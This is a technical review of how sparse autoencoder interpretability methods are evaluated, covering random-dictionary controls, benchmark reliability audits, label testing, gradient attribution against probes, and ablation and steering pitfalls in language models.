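### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues next asked whether such tests can distinguish a trained dictionary from one with parts fixed at random values. They made three kinds of partly random dictionary, mainly for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. With a frozen decoder, the decoder directions stay random, but training still shapes the encoder. With a frozen encoder, training adjusts only the firing thresholds and the decoder. With a soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

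In their headline figures, frozen dictionaries score 0.87 on automated interpretability, 0.69 on sparse probing with one latent, and 0.73 on causal editing, measured with RAVEL. Fully trained dictionaries score 0.90, 0.72 and 0.72 on the same tests. The frozen scores come from different frozen dictionaries, and the full results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 are less even.

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
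|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The frozen decoder nearly matches the trained dictionary at probing with one latent but is far behind at editing, while the reverse is true of the soft-frozen decoder. Across three layers in two models, the trained dictionaries scored significantly higher in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing with one latent and 20 of 30 on editing. So the frozen dictionaries are worse, but often by too little for a good score to show that a dictionary has found the model's features.

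At the other two layers, the editing results have little bearing either way. Every dictionary, trained or frozen, scored between 0.48 and 0.54.

### Is a soft-frozen dictionary random?

The soft-frozen decoder gives the most striking result, but it is also the least random of the three. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of length 0.6 at right angles to it, and training can set that component's direction freely. In 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so a component of 0.6 toward a real feature is a strong learned signal. Training also shapes the encoder without restriction.

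Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of an arbitrary feature lying within the permitted range of any starting direction is below 1 in 10³¹⁵. The latents are therefore very unlikely to match an arbitrary feature closely, but the calculation doesn't rule out the partial match of 0.6, which may be enough for an edit to work.

Their own further tests suggest that the learned part matters. When they raised the minimum similarity to the random starting direction from 0.8 to 0.95, the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68, which they take as evidence that the test is insensitive to learning. Yet a direction with a similarity of 0.95 still has a learned component of up to 0.31. With the same kind of random start and no movement, the score was 0.56, which is 0.12 lower than at 0.95 and a larger drop than the 0.05 between 0.8 and 0.95.

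One result supports their interpretation. An ordinary JumpReLU SAE reached an explained variance of 0.80, close to its final 0.86, after only 5% of its training, when most of its decoder directions were still near their random starting points. Ordinary training may thus achieve good reconstruction early through small adjustments. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current tests and leave open whether SAEs can find real features.

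*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, May 2026), an audit by one of the SAEBench researchers, includes a stricter comparison. One control dictionary had random weights throughout, with its threshold adjusted to match the L0 of a trained Gemma Scope SAE. Another kept the trained encoder but shuffled the decoder directions among the latents.

| Dictionary | Probing, five latents | Automated interpretability | RAVEL |
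|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.858 | 0.790 | 0.697 |
| Trained encoder, shuffled decoder | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.290 |
| Fully random | 0.744 | 0.694 | 0.291 |

The fully random dictionary did worse on all six benchmarks in the audit, so the scores respond to training. But its 74% accuracy with five latents is still a high baseline, because among thousands of random directions, some will correlate with almost any concept.

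The shuffled dictionary helps explain the frozen-decoder results. Shuffling had no measurable effect on probing or interpretability because neither test uses the decoder. A dictionary with a trained encoder can score well on both tests even if its latents add meaningless directions to the activation. Such scores cannot show that ablating or steering a latent would affect the concept in its label.

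### Dictionaries for untrained models

A different control randomizes the language model and trains the dictionary normally. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with open language models from the Pythia family that have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In some versions, they replaced the weights with random numbers of similar scale, sometimes keeping the learned word embeddings. In another, they used the model's weights from before training.

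To score 100 latents from each SAE, a language model read passages with some words highlighted and used each latent's description to decide whether the highlighting was correct. In many settings, especially with larger models, latents from random and trained models got similar interpretability scores, and explained variance was often similar too. The interpretability scores fell to near chance in a control where each occurrence of a word got a fresh random vector.

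The random-transformer control suggests that the labels come from structure in the text rather than from anything the model has learned. In a transformer with random weights, a given word still starts from the same vector each time, and the random layers can preserve much of that information. An SAE can then learn a latent that fires on one word, and a judge can describe that latent accurately.

Heap and colleagues did find that trained and random models differ in how widely each latent's firing spreads across distinct words. In trained models, this spread grew in later layers, which fits the idea that later latents represent more abstract concepts. In random models, latents tended to stay specific to one or a few words. The spread is only a rough measure of abstraction, but it distinguishes trained models from random ones, which the interpretability score does not.

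The rise in a model's own loss when reconstructions replace its activations can't be used for this comparison, because a random model predicts text badly with either. The score is meaningful only for the trained model. An SAE could also, in a sense, describe a random network faithfully, since the network does transform its input in a definite way. The results therefore show only that a good label score is not evidence of a learned computation, not that the latents are false.

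Model size affects the result. The gap between trained and random models was larger for the smallest Pythia models, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that interpretability scores did separate trained single-layer transformers from random ones.

### Which benchmarks survive the audit

Chanin's audit covers the same five tests, plus sae-probes, a variant of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5. The audit leaves out SAEBench's tests for absorption and for removing knowledge.

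Chanin first ran each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed, so any variation in the scores came from the test. The table gives each test's average score and the smallest difference that would be reliable at 95% confidence when comparing two SAEs with one run each.

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
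| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| SCR, 10 latents ablated | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents ablated | 0.094 | 0.083 |

By this measure, the 0.03 difference in sparse probing between a frozen and a trained dictionary is too small to detect from single runs. TPP is much less sensitive, since an SAE would need to score nearly twice the average to be detectably better.

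For the second check, Chanin trained four quite different SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens and tested them at 28 points during training. A useful quality score should generally rise as training continues, but SCR and TPP fell when the tests ablated 500 latents. With the standard setting of 10 latents, SCR still fell for two of the four SAEs. Choosing SAEs by these scores would mean stopping training early or not training at all.

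Chanin also trained four close variants of the Matryoshka design, each from three random seeds. Only seven of the 34 metric versions reliably distinguished differences between the variants from random variation. Four were reconstruction measures, two were versions of sae-probes, and one was RAVEL's combined score. On several others, including sparse probing with one latent and SCR with 10 latents, each seed favored a different variant. No benchmark distinguished SAEs as clearly as mean squared error did.

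For the third check, Chanin used artificial activations with 16,384 known features, some arranged in hierarchies. The audit compared 35 SAEs by their benchmark scores and by how closely their decoder directions matched the true ones. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that a benchmark's scores ranked the SAEs in the same order as their closeness to the true directions.

Sparse probing did fairly well on the concepts it should have been able to detect, with correlations of 0.48 to 0.87, but it distinguished poorly between good SAEs and better ones. With 16 latents, nearly every SAE exceeded 99% accuracy on single features, although their average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

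At 10 latents, scores on targeted probe perturbation (TPP) had a correlation of −0.03 with dictionary quality. For spurious correlation removal (SCR), the correlation was 0.65 at 10 latents but −0.64 at 500, so better dictionaries tended to score worse at 500. Even at 10 latents, a perfect dictionary built from the true features had a lower SCR score than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP. This weakens some earlier evidence. SCR and TPP were two of the five metrics that favored Matryoshka SAEs, though sparse probing and RAVEL also favored them. When Karvonen tested a short period of output training, ReLU SAEs improved on sparse probing and RAVEL but got worse on SCR, and that decline is now only weak evidence that the training hurt them.

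The audit rates sae-probes as the most reliable benchmark and attributes this to its larger set of datasets and more careful classifier training. Like ordinary sparse probing, though, sae-probes tests only prediction, and shuffling the decoder left its score unchanged at 0.881.

RAVEL is the most relevant of the surviving tests to faithfulness, because it has low noise, responds to the decoder and runs the language model. Chanin could not check it against known answers, because the artificial data have no language model to edit. The known answers for sparse probing are therefore directions in the data, with no later layers that could use or ignore them. A RAVEL score depends on later layers, but only on how they respond to an edited activation.

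## Labels and correlations, and why they do not fix a causal effect

A latent's label is a guess about when the latent fires, usually based on the passages that activate it most. To choose latents to steer or ablate, researchers often rank them by how closely their firing correlates with a behavior. Labels and correlations both describe the model running normally, so in general neither determines what will happen when someone edits the latent.

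### Labels as hypotheses

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, examined latents from public SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B. An automated pipeline had labeled one latent in layer 29 "references to coffee". The latent fires on "coffee shop", but it also fires on "coffin", because it responds to the token "coff". Another latent, labeled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences", fires just as readily on a photographer's "perfect exposure".

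Other labels fit their latents. For example, a coffee latent in layer 18 fired more strongly the more closely a sentence related to coffee, and it also fired on German and Japanese translations. Ronge and colleagues chose only a few examples, so their results show that labels can fail but not how often.

Steering tests can fail to expose a bad label. Given a prompt about five people lowering something at a funeral, the unedited model wrote about a coffin. With the layer 29 latent pushed strongly negative, it wrote "casket" instead, so the edit affected the token the latent responds to. Someone who had tried the edit only on prompts about drinks might have taken the result as support for the label "references to coffee".

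A label should therefore be tested on passages that were not used to write it. Some should be unseen positives, which fit the label. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), a language model uses only the description to write varied sentences that should activate the latent strongly. If they don't, the label is wrong or too broad. But a "coffee" label for the "coff" latent would probably pass this test, since sentences about coffee do activate it. Detecting that mistake requires hard negatives, which are passages that don't fit the label but resemble those that activate the latent. Here, they would include passages about coffins, which a random sample would rarely contain.

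The test also has to cover weak activations, because a label can fit the strongest examples and fail on the rest. Bricken and colleagues suspected that some unrelated meanings go unnoticed at low activation levels. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a procedure that addresses all of this. It uses one set of articles for writing labels and another for testing them. The model that writes the label is given up to ten of the strongest examples, plus five from each quarter of the latent's activations when sorted by strength. A second model then tests the label on new passages. These include up to 50 that activate the latent at various strengths, 50 random ones that do not, and up to 50 that do not activate it but do activate another latent with a similar decoder direction.

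A label that passes is good evidence for the prediction claim, but not for the editing claim.

### Accurate latents that change nothing

In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on artificial languages with known grammars. One language consists of arithmetic expressions with the operator written first, so the model must track how many expressions are still missing. An SAE trained on the output of the model's first block had a latent that fired exactly when the string needed one more expression.

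Menon and colleagues then held this latent at its maximum, at zero, or at the negative of its maximum while the model completed a string. If the model counted with this latent, some of these settings should have made it stop too early or too late. In the examples they report, the strings needed four, one, two and eight more expressions, and the model added exactly that many under every setting. In a model of simple English sentences, clamping a latent that fired only on adjectives likewise had no visible effect on the mix of parts of speech or on how many sentences were grammatical.

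These results show that a latent can match a variable the task requires yet give no control over it. The models may still use the two variables. More than 99% of the strings they generate are valid, so the arithmetic model must count somehow, and it may store the count in several places.

Menon and colleagues next added a term to the SAE's training loss to encourage predictable effects. For two tokens with similar latent values, they blended the values in some proportion and penalized the SAE if the model's output differed from the two separate outputs blended in the same proportion. Clamping the adjective latent then shifted the parts of speech as expected, but the share of grammatical sentences fell sharply once the shift became large.

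The new loss is biased toward latents whose effect on the output is close to linear. It produced latents for adjectives, verbs and adverbs, which in this grammar allow the same next words wherever they appear. It produced none for nouns, whose next word depends on context, and none for the arithmetic language. All these results come from two-layer models of artificial languages, so they show what can happen in a language model but not how common it is.

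### The first-order effect of an edit

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give a mathematical account of why this happens. They define the effect of an edit as

α(Δ) = E[Δ(H)ᵀ∇F(H)]

H is the model's activations at one layer for a prompt, and F(H) is the output of interest, such as the log-probability of the correct answer. Δ(H) is the edit to those activations. Steering makes the same edit for every prompt, while ablation removes the latent's contribution to H, which varies by prompt. The gradient ∇F(H) gives the rate at which the output changes as each number in H increases. The dot product of the gradient and the edit gives the change in output that would result if those rates stayed constant throughout the edit. E averages this over prompts.

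Guo and colleagues call α the attribution of the edit. In the invented model whose output is twice the coefficient on u, the gradient is 2 along u and 0 along v. Adding 1 to the coefficient on u therefore has an attribution of 2, and adding 1 to the coefficient on v has an attribution of 0.

Attribution patching estimates the effect of editing each of thousands of latents without running the edits. It uses the gradient for a prompt, computed in a single backward pass (the calculation that training uses to adjust weights).

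### What natural activations leave open

Suppose that u and v are always equal in some sample of text. The sample then contains only two kinds of activation, one with both directions off and an output of 0, and one with both on and an output of 2. The rules 2u, 2v, u + v and 5u − 3v all fit these data perfectly, but under them, raising v alone by 1 changes the output by 0, 2, 1 and −3 respectively. Collecting more text of the same kind would not show which rule is correct, because u and v would still always be equal.

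Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this. The observed span is the set of all linear combinations of the differences between activations in the data. If any part of the average edit lies outside this span, one can change the rule F so that it slopes differently in the unobserved direction but gives the same output on every activation in the data. Such changes leave all correlations, rank tests and probe coefficients the same, but they can give α any value, positive or negative. The result assumes that nothing else known about F rules out these changes.

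In Guo and colleagues' experiments, a median of over 99.9% of a steering edit's length lay outside the observed span, largely because they compared at most eleven prompts at a time. The differences among eleven activations span at most ten dimensions, whereas a single token's activation in these models has between 768 and 4,096. A large sample of text would span far more, and they do not claim otherwise.

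### Three errors in a probe's prediction

Even when the data do cover the edit, a correlation with one latent can give the wrong answer. To compare the two on the same scale, Guo and colleagues fit a straight line that predicts the output from the latent's score, which is the dot product of its decoder direction with the final token's activation. They multiply the line's slope by the average change that the edit makes to the score. This gives the probe's predicted change, ρ, and its difference from the attribution has exactly three parts:

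ρ − α = s + c − e

The omitted-variable term, c, arises when the latent's score is correlated with something else that affects the output. On the original inputs of the invented model, where v usually matches u, the line relating the output to v has a slope of about 1.35. The probe therefore predicts that adding 1 to v will raise the output by about 1.35. The true effect is zero, and the slope reflects the effect of u. The term c also covers edits to tokens that the probe does not read.

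The Stein residual, s, comes from curvature, because a line drawn through several prompts can have a different slope from the curve at those prompts. In an example from Guo and colleagues, the output is x³ and x is either −1 or 1. The line between the two points has a slope of 1, but the curve has a slope of 3 at both. The residual is zero if the output is linear in the activations or if the activations are normally distributed, which sparse codes are not.

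The edit–gradient covariance, e, matters when larger edits fall on prompts where the model is more sensitive. It is zero for steering, because the edit is the same on every prompt, but not for ablation. Suppose the output is x²/4 and x is 0 or 2 equally often. The fitted line has a slope of 1/2 and ablation lowers x by 1 on average, so the probe predicts an average drop of 1/2. But ablation changes x only on prompts where x is 2. The gradient there is 1, so the average attribution over all prompts is −1.

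In this last example, the probe gives the correct effect for the full ablation. Setting x to zero lowers the output by 1 on half the prompts and does not change it on the rest, so the average drop is 1/2. The gradient predicts twice that because the curve flattens as x falls. An attribution is accurate for small edits but can be wrong for an ablation, which may be a large edit.

### Predictions and real edits in four models

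Guo and colleagues tested both kinds of prediction on one SAE in each of four models, using eleven tasks such as naming capitals, finding antonyms and subtracting. They compared prompts only within strata, which are groups of prompts with the same task, answer and length. They chose latents mainly with FDFI, a feature-importance score that allows for correlations between latents. Like other discovery scores, however, FDFI uses only natural activations and outputs.

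One of their examples uses the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", for which Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. FDFI selected 39 latents for this task. Ablating the top-ranked latent raised the probability only to 0.353, while ablating the 23rd-ranked latent raised it to 0.403, even though the first edit was four times as large. The gradient estimates were close to both results.

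This example is only an illustration, and the results across all tasks are better evidence. Guo and colleagues picked it after seeing their overall results, using a rule that the latents chosen by attribution must have larger effects than those chosen by FDFI. No other case qualified. On two similar prompts, ablating the 23rd latent raised the probability of the right answer by only about 0.01.

| Model | Gradient, correct sign | Probe, correct sign | Gradient, correlation with real effect | Probe, correlation with real effect |
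|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 0.57 | −0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 0.97 | 0.42 |

The table covers single-latent ablations that had some effect. The gradient nearly always predicts whether the answer becomes more or less likely, but in the Gemma models it predicts the size of the change much less reliably.

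The probe's 17–35% is worse than a coin toss, mostly because a prediction of no change counts as an error. This probe reads only the final token, where many latents never fire, and it predicts no change for those latents. This problem largely disappeared when Guo and colleagues fitted probes to averages over all the prompt's tokens, but those probes still disagreed with the attribution's sign in 16–54% of cases, depending on the model and the type of average. They are better than the probe in the table, but in three of the four models they are still a poor guide to the direction of an effect.

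The probe also overestimates the effect of steering. For latents that FDFI selected, the median attribution of a steering edit was only 3–5% of the size of the probe's prediction. Small strata make the probe's slope noisy, which could produce some of this gap. But in simulations with no true gap, noise never produced a median ratio as low as the observed one, so the overall gap is real. The evidence is weaker for individual latents, since only 227 of 756 latent–task pairs had a gap that statistical tests could distinguish from noise.

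The gradient is less accurate for larger edits. Guo and colleagues' smallest steering steps typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%, and the attribution matched the real effect almost exactly, as expected of a first-order approximation. When they added an amount equal to the latent's maximum activation, the real effect differed from the attribution by more than half for 4–24% of the FDFI-selected pairs. At five times the maximum, this happened for 65–74% of them. Edits that large are common enough for this error to matter. Ronge and colleagues describe an Anthropic demonstration that set a "transit infrastructure" latent to five times its maximum, after which the model's advice for reaching a grocery store changed from "Walk" to "Walk across the bridge".

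Attribution was also better than correlation for choosing latents. The sets it chose had larger effects on new prompts in all 28 model–task comparisons, partly because the method is designed to find sets with large effects. They also had larger effects than sets chosen by FDFI in 23 of the 28, but that difference was not statistically clear.

All of this requires an open model. The gradient provides information that correlation lacks because it is computed from the model's weights, so recorded activations and outputs are not enough to compute it. A large attribution supports only the editing claim, since the tilted latent in the invented model would have one despite being unfaithful.

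### Explaining a probe instead of the model

The gradient also has to be taken through the system whose causal effects are being studied. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) trained probes to classify movie reviews as positive or negative from the SAE latents of GPT-2 Small. They then compared two gradient-based methods with SHAP, which divides a prediction among its inputs by averaging how much each input adds in different combinations with the others. They checked all three methods against the effects of editing latents in GPT-2 itself, measured by how much an edit changed the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

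For a probe with one hidden layer, the three methods agreed fairly well on which latents mattered, with rank correlations of 0.42–0.80. But their scores correlated only weakly with the size of the real steering effects (0.20–0.28) and had no reliable relationship with the direction of those effects. The methods agree because they explain the same probe, but GPT-2 may not use the latents that the probe uses. The poor results for gradients here are therefore compatible with the good results that Guo and colleagues report for gradients of the language model's own output.

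Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited the reviews, so they knew what had changed. After they added a clause with clear sentiment, SHAP ranked a latent whose activation had changed above an unchanged one 79% of the time. After they deleted the only sentiment word, the rate fell to 52%, about the same as guessing. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes across many latents. The study covers one small model, one SAE and one task, and many of its correlations did not survive correction for multiple tests.

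### Interpretability and steering across 90 dictionaries

If clear labels indicated useful latents, dictionaries with higher interpretability scores should also be better for steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* by training 90 SAEs across three language models, five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity. They took the interpretability score from SAEBench and scored steering by having a language model judge whether the steered text expressed the intended concept, followed the instruction and read fluently.

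The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.298. Ignoring ties, this means the more interpretable SAE in a pair was also better at steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Differences in sparsity seem to explain part of this association. Among SAEs with similar sparsity, the average correlation was 0.17, with a confidence interval that included zero. The correlation was strongest, at 0.54, for the sparsest dictionaries, with an L0 of about 50, and there was no clear association at an L0 of 160 or more.

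Wang and colleagues then selected latents by how much amplifying each one changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. This raised steering scores by 53% over the best earlier selection method, which also used effects on the output. Among the selected latents, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to about zero. Some of this drop may be an artifact, because selecting latents with strong effects leaves less variation in steering scores for interpretability to explain.

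These correlations compare whole dictionaries, each scored on a sample of its latents, so they can't show whether a well-labeled latent steers better than a poorly labeled one in the same SAE. A low steering score can mean either that the latent had little effect or that it had a large effect that made the text less fluent.

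## Testing a feature by ablation and steering

Researchers can use labels, correlations and gradient attributions to choose which latents to test. They then test a latent by editing it and comparing the model's output with that of an unedited run. The result is easy to misread because the edit may change more than the latent, and the model may respond in a way it never does on ordinary text.

### Keeping the error term

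Write the activation as h = b + Dz + e, where z holds the latents' values, D their decoder directions, b the decoder's offset and e the error term. To change the values from z to z′, Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend an edit that keeps the error:

h′ = b + Dz′ + e = h + D(z′ − z)

The edit adds only the difference between the latents' new and old contributions. Passing b + Dz′ to the next layer instead would also delete the reconstruction error e, so the result would mix the effect of the edit with the effect of losing e.

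In the worked example from the start, the activation was (1.28, 1.54, 1.00), latents A and C fired, and the error term was (0.20, 0.10, 0.20). Suppose again that the model uses only the third number, so A has no effect on the output. Let the output equal that number.

| Edit | Activation passed on | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1.28, 1.54, 1.00) | 1.00 |
| Ablate A, keep the error | (0.20, 0.10, 1.00) | 1.00 |
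| Ablate A, drop the error | (0, 0, 0.80) | 0.80 |
| Ablate nothing, drop the error | (1.08, 1.44, 0.80) | 0.80 |

Without the error term, A appears to supply a fifth of the output, but the last row shows that the whole drop comes from omitting that term.

Part of *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) uses another clean comparison, running the model on the reconstruction with and without the latent. The error is missing from both runs. In the example, both outputs are 0.80, which correctly gives A no effect. However, this method measures the latent's effect in a model that is already running on a reconstruction, a problem that keeping the error avoids.

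### What each edit can show

Researchers use four main edits, which differ in the value they give the latent.

| Edit | New value of the latent | What a change in the output suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-ablation | Zero | The latent's firing is necessary for the original output |
| Mean-ablation | Its average over a sample | The latent's departure from its average is necessary |
| Patching | Its value on another input | The latent's difference between the two inputs matters |
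| Steering | Its current value plus a chosen amount | Adding the direction is sufficient for the effect |

Zero-ablation changes nothing on tokens where the latent is off, but mean-ablation turns the latent slightly on there. In the invented model, the output is twice the coefficient on u, and u is on for 10% of tokens. Zero-ablating u lowers the output by 2 on those tokens. Mean-ablation sets the coefficient to 0.1 everywhere, which lowers the output by 1.8 where u was on and raises it by 0.2 where u was off. These changes average to zero over all tokens, so researchers have to report the two groups separately or average the absolute changes.

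The effect of an ablation also depends on which tokens it is applied to. Guo and colleagues found 548 latent-task pairs in which zero-ablating the latent had a non-negligible estimated effect. In 213 of them, the latent never fired on the prompt's last token, so ablating it only there would have changed nothing.

Patching can test either necessity or sufficiency, depending on its direction. In an example from *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, the model completes "The Colosseum is in" while one component is set to the value it had for "The Eiffel Tower is in". If the model answers "Paris", that value was sufficient to change the answer in this context. The reverse patch, from the Colosseum prompt into the Eiffel Tower prompt, tests whether the component's original value was necessary for "Paris".

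These conclusions apply only to the inputs tested. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that another feature might compensate for an ablated one on a different input distribution, and that steering may bypass the earlier computation that normally produces the feature. A latent can therefore be sufficient for a behavior that the model usually produces without it.

### Null edits, matched edits and side effects

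A null edit sets z′ = z. If the edit keeps the error term, this returns the original activation, and any change in the output points to a mistake in the code. If the edit drops the error term, the null edit measures the reconstruction damage, as in the last row of the first table.

Comparing an edit with another of the same size shows whether any disturbance of that strength would have had a similar effect. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied the latents that distinguish a chat model's default assistant from the characters it plays. They steered Gemma 3 4B with each latent, at plus and minus twice its peak activation, and generated 72 responses in six groups of 12. A latent passed if, in at least two groups, a judge model found its effect in at least 10 of the 12 responses.

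They then applied the same test to random directions of similar size. At the three layers they studied, 72%, 60% and 40% of the random directions passed, so a visible, repeatable effect is weak evidence that a latent is special. The kind of effect was more informative. Of the random directions that passed, 69–85% had no clear effect shared across most groups, compared with 21–26% of the selected latents. Several latents made a character behave like the assistant, but none of these random directions did.

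A good control for ablation is to remove other latents that fire about as often and as strongly as the targeted ones. Hoang and colleagues did this with Gemma 2 2B, keeping the error term. In one task, the prompt assigns labels to pairs of trigger words, and the model has to give the right label for a new list of words. They selected nine TopK SAE latents that fired consistently on this task. On prompts that the model originally got right, ablating these latents cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating nine matched latents left it at 93.6% on average. The gap was much smaller for a copying task with a ReLU SAE, where accuracy was 95.7% after the targeted ablation and 98.3% after the matched ones.

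Researchers also need to measure side effects, meaning changes in behaviors that the latent shouldn't affect. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that many proposed features affect several behaviors at once, which leaves their role unclear. Side effects weaken the claim that a latent is specific to one behavior, but the latent still affects that behavior.

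### When other latents carry the same feature

A model can use a latent's feature even if ablating the latent has no effect, as the earlier example of two copied variables showed. Danilov and colleagues avoided ablation for two reasons. An SAE may spread one feature over several latents, so the others remain after one is ablated. The model may also hold the same information at several tokens, so later layers can recover it from an unedited token. In a preliminary check, ablating a single latent rarely changed the behavior they had already linked to it.

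They addressed this by steering in both directions. Steering a latent upward can produce a visible effect no matter how many other latents carry the feature. One latent at layer 9, for example, is active through long stretches of a character's speech. Steering it upward made responses more literary, and steering it downward made the model stop speaking as the character and instead describe, as an assistant, how it would play the part. The downward effect was strongest when they also steered a second latent with a similar role, which is consistent with several latents contributing to the same behavior.

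However, steering tests sufficiency rather than necessity. It can show what effects a direction can have, but not whether the unedited model relies on it. Joint ablation is better evidence of use if it covers all the relevant latents and tokens, but it shows only that the set as a whole matters. The nine latents in the labeling task could include one that does nothing. To check a particular latent, researchers can ablate the other eight and see whether ablating the ninth lowers accuracy further.

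Redundancy can also appear only after the edit. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* notes that some later components are normally inactive but take over when an earlier one changes. Researchers can look for this by holding the later components at their original values during the ablation.

### A pathway that is dormant in normal operation

The opposite mistake is to conclude that the model uses a latent when it doesn't. Makelov, Lange and Nanda, in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how a successful patch can lead to this mistake. The patched direction combines two others. The activation along the first, the disconnected direction, differs between the inputs but has no effect on later layers. The activation along the second, the dormant direction, is the same on both inputs but could change the output if it varied. The patch uses the difference along the disconnected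 direction to change the activation along the dormant one.

Lamsiyah and colleagues give an example in which the activation has three numbers. Input A produces (2, 0, 1), input B produces (0, 0, 0), and the model's output is the sum of the second and third numbers. The output is 1 for A and 0 for B, and the third number causes the whole difference. The first number is disconnected because the output doesn't depend on it, and the second is dormant because it can affect the output but is 0 for both inputs.

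Suppose a latent uses the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 in both its encoder and its decoder. Its value is the dot product of v with the activation, which is 2/√2 = √2 for A and 0 for B, so it detects A perfectly. Patching the latent's value from A into B adds √2 × v = (1, 1, 0) to B's activation. The output rises from 0 to 1, as it would if the latent carried the answer.

Ablation gives the same false result. Subtracting the latent's contribution from A gives (2, 0, 1) − (1, 1, 0) = (1, −1, 1), and the output falls from 1 to 0. The latent has now passed tests of detection, necessity and sufficiency, even though the model normally computes its output from the third number alone.

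Patching the components separately exposes the problem.

| Patched from A into B | Resulting activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| The latent's direction v | (1, 1, 0) | 1 |
| First number only | (2, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Second number only | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Third number only | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |

If v were the model's own variable, at least one of its two parts would carry the answer alone. In a real network, researchers can sometimes find the disconnected part from the weights. An MLP layer has more neurons than its output has dimensions, so its output matrix must map many directions in neuron activation space to zero. Researchers can remove the disconnected part from the patched direction and test whether patching along the remainder still works.

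Makelov and colleagues found a case of this problem in the earlier task of completing a sentence with the recipient's name. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching it changes the output as intended. DAS found a direction in one MLP layer that seemed to encode the names' positions, even though earlier work had found that this layer contributed very little. The direction it found in the residual stream, however, passed further tests of its role. Makelov and colleagues argue that patches to the residual stream are less prone to the problem.

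Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the definition also applies to intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the cases found in practice to how the directions were trained and evaluated. Part of the dispute is over what "dormant" means. A layer could contain two active directions for the same variable whose effects normally cancel, and a patch might change only one of them. Makelov and colleagues accept that this account is mathematically equivalent but find it implausible, because it would require such pairs in nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components.

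### Activations outside the natural range

In the example, ablation moved the second number to −1, a value that neither input produces. Edits to real models often create activations that no text would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves that, when natural activations lie on most kinds of curved surface, swapping single coordinates between them will eventually produce a point off the surface. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on a circle of radius 1, but replacing the first coordinate of (1, 0) with that of (0, 1) gives (0, 0), the center of the circle. The paper also found activations that diverge from natural ones in practice, including in SAE reconstructions.

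An edit can produce unnatural activations even when the error term is kept, because the coefficient may be too large or the edit may turn on two latents that never fire together. Patching in a value that the latent takes on real text is safer than choosing one, though its combination with the other latents can still be unnatural. When steering, researchers can vary the strength and check that the effect appears within the latent's normal range.

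Steering can also follow the curved surface on which natural activations lie. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) fits a surface to those activations and steers along it, so every intermediate activation stays on the surface. If a model arranges the days of the week on a circle, this method would move from Monday to Thursday through Tuesday and Wednesday, whereas ordinary steering would cut across the circle's interior. The method requires knowing the surface's shape in advance.

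Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, found that an edit can be misleading even when it stays close to natural activations. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt but could respond to edits. Liu and Chen then switched the pathways off to identify which successful edits had depended on them.

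Each detection method received a score from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Two common measures of distance from natural activations scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on a task about choosing "he" or "she", and neither exceeded 0.62 on either task. Edits that worked through a planted pathway were often closer to natural activations than edits that worked through the model's own mechanism. This is probably because a small edit was enough to change the answer through the planted pathway, while the model's own mechanism needed a larger one.

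A test of the later layers worked better. Liu and Chen limited each later neuron's activation to its range on natural prompts with the same output, and measured how much of the model's decision disappeared. The test scored 0.82–1.00 when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, but 0.39–0.70 in the three larger models when every neuron stayed in range and only their combination was unusual.

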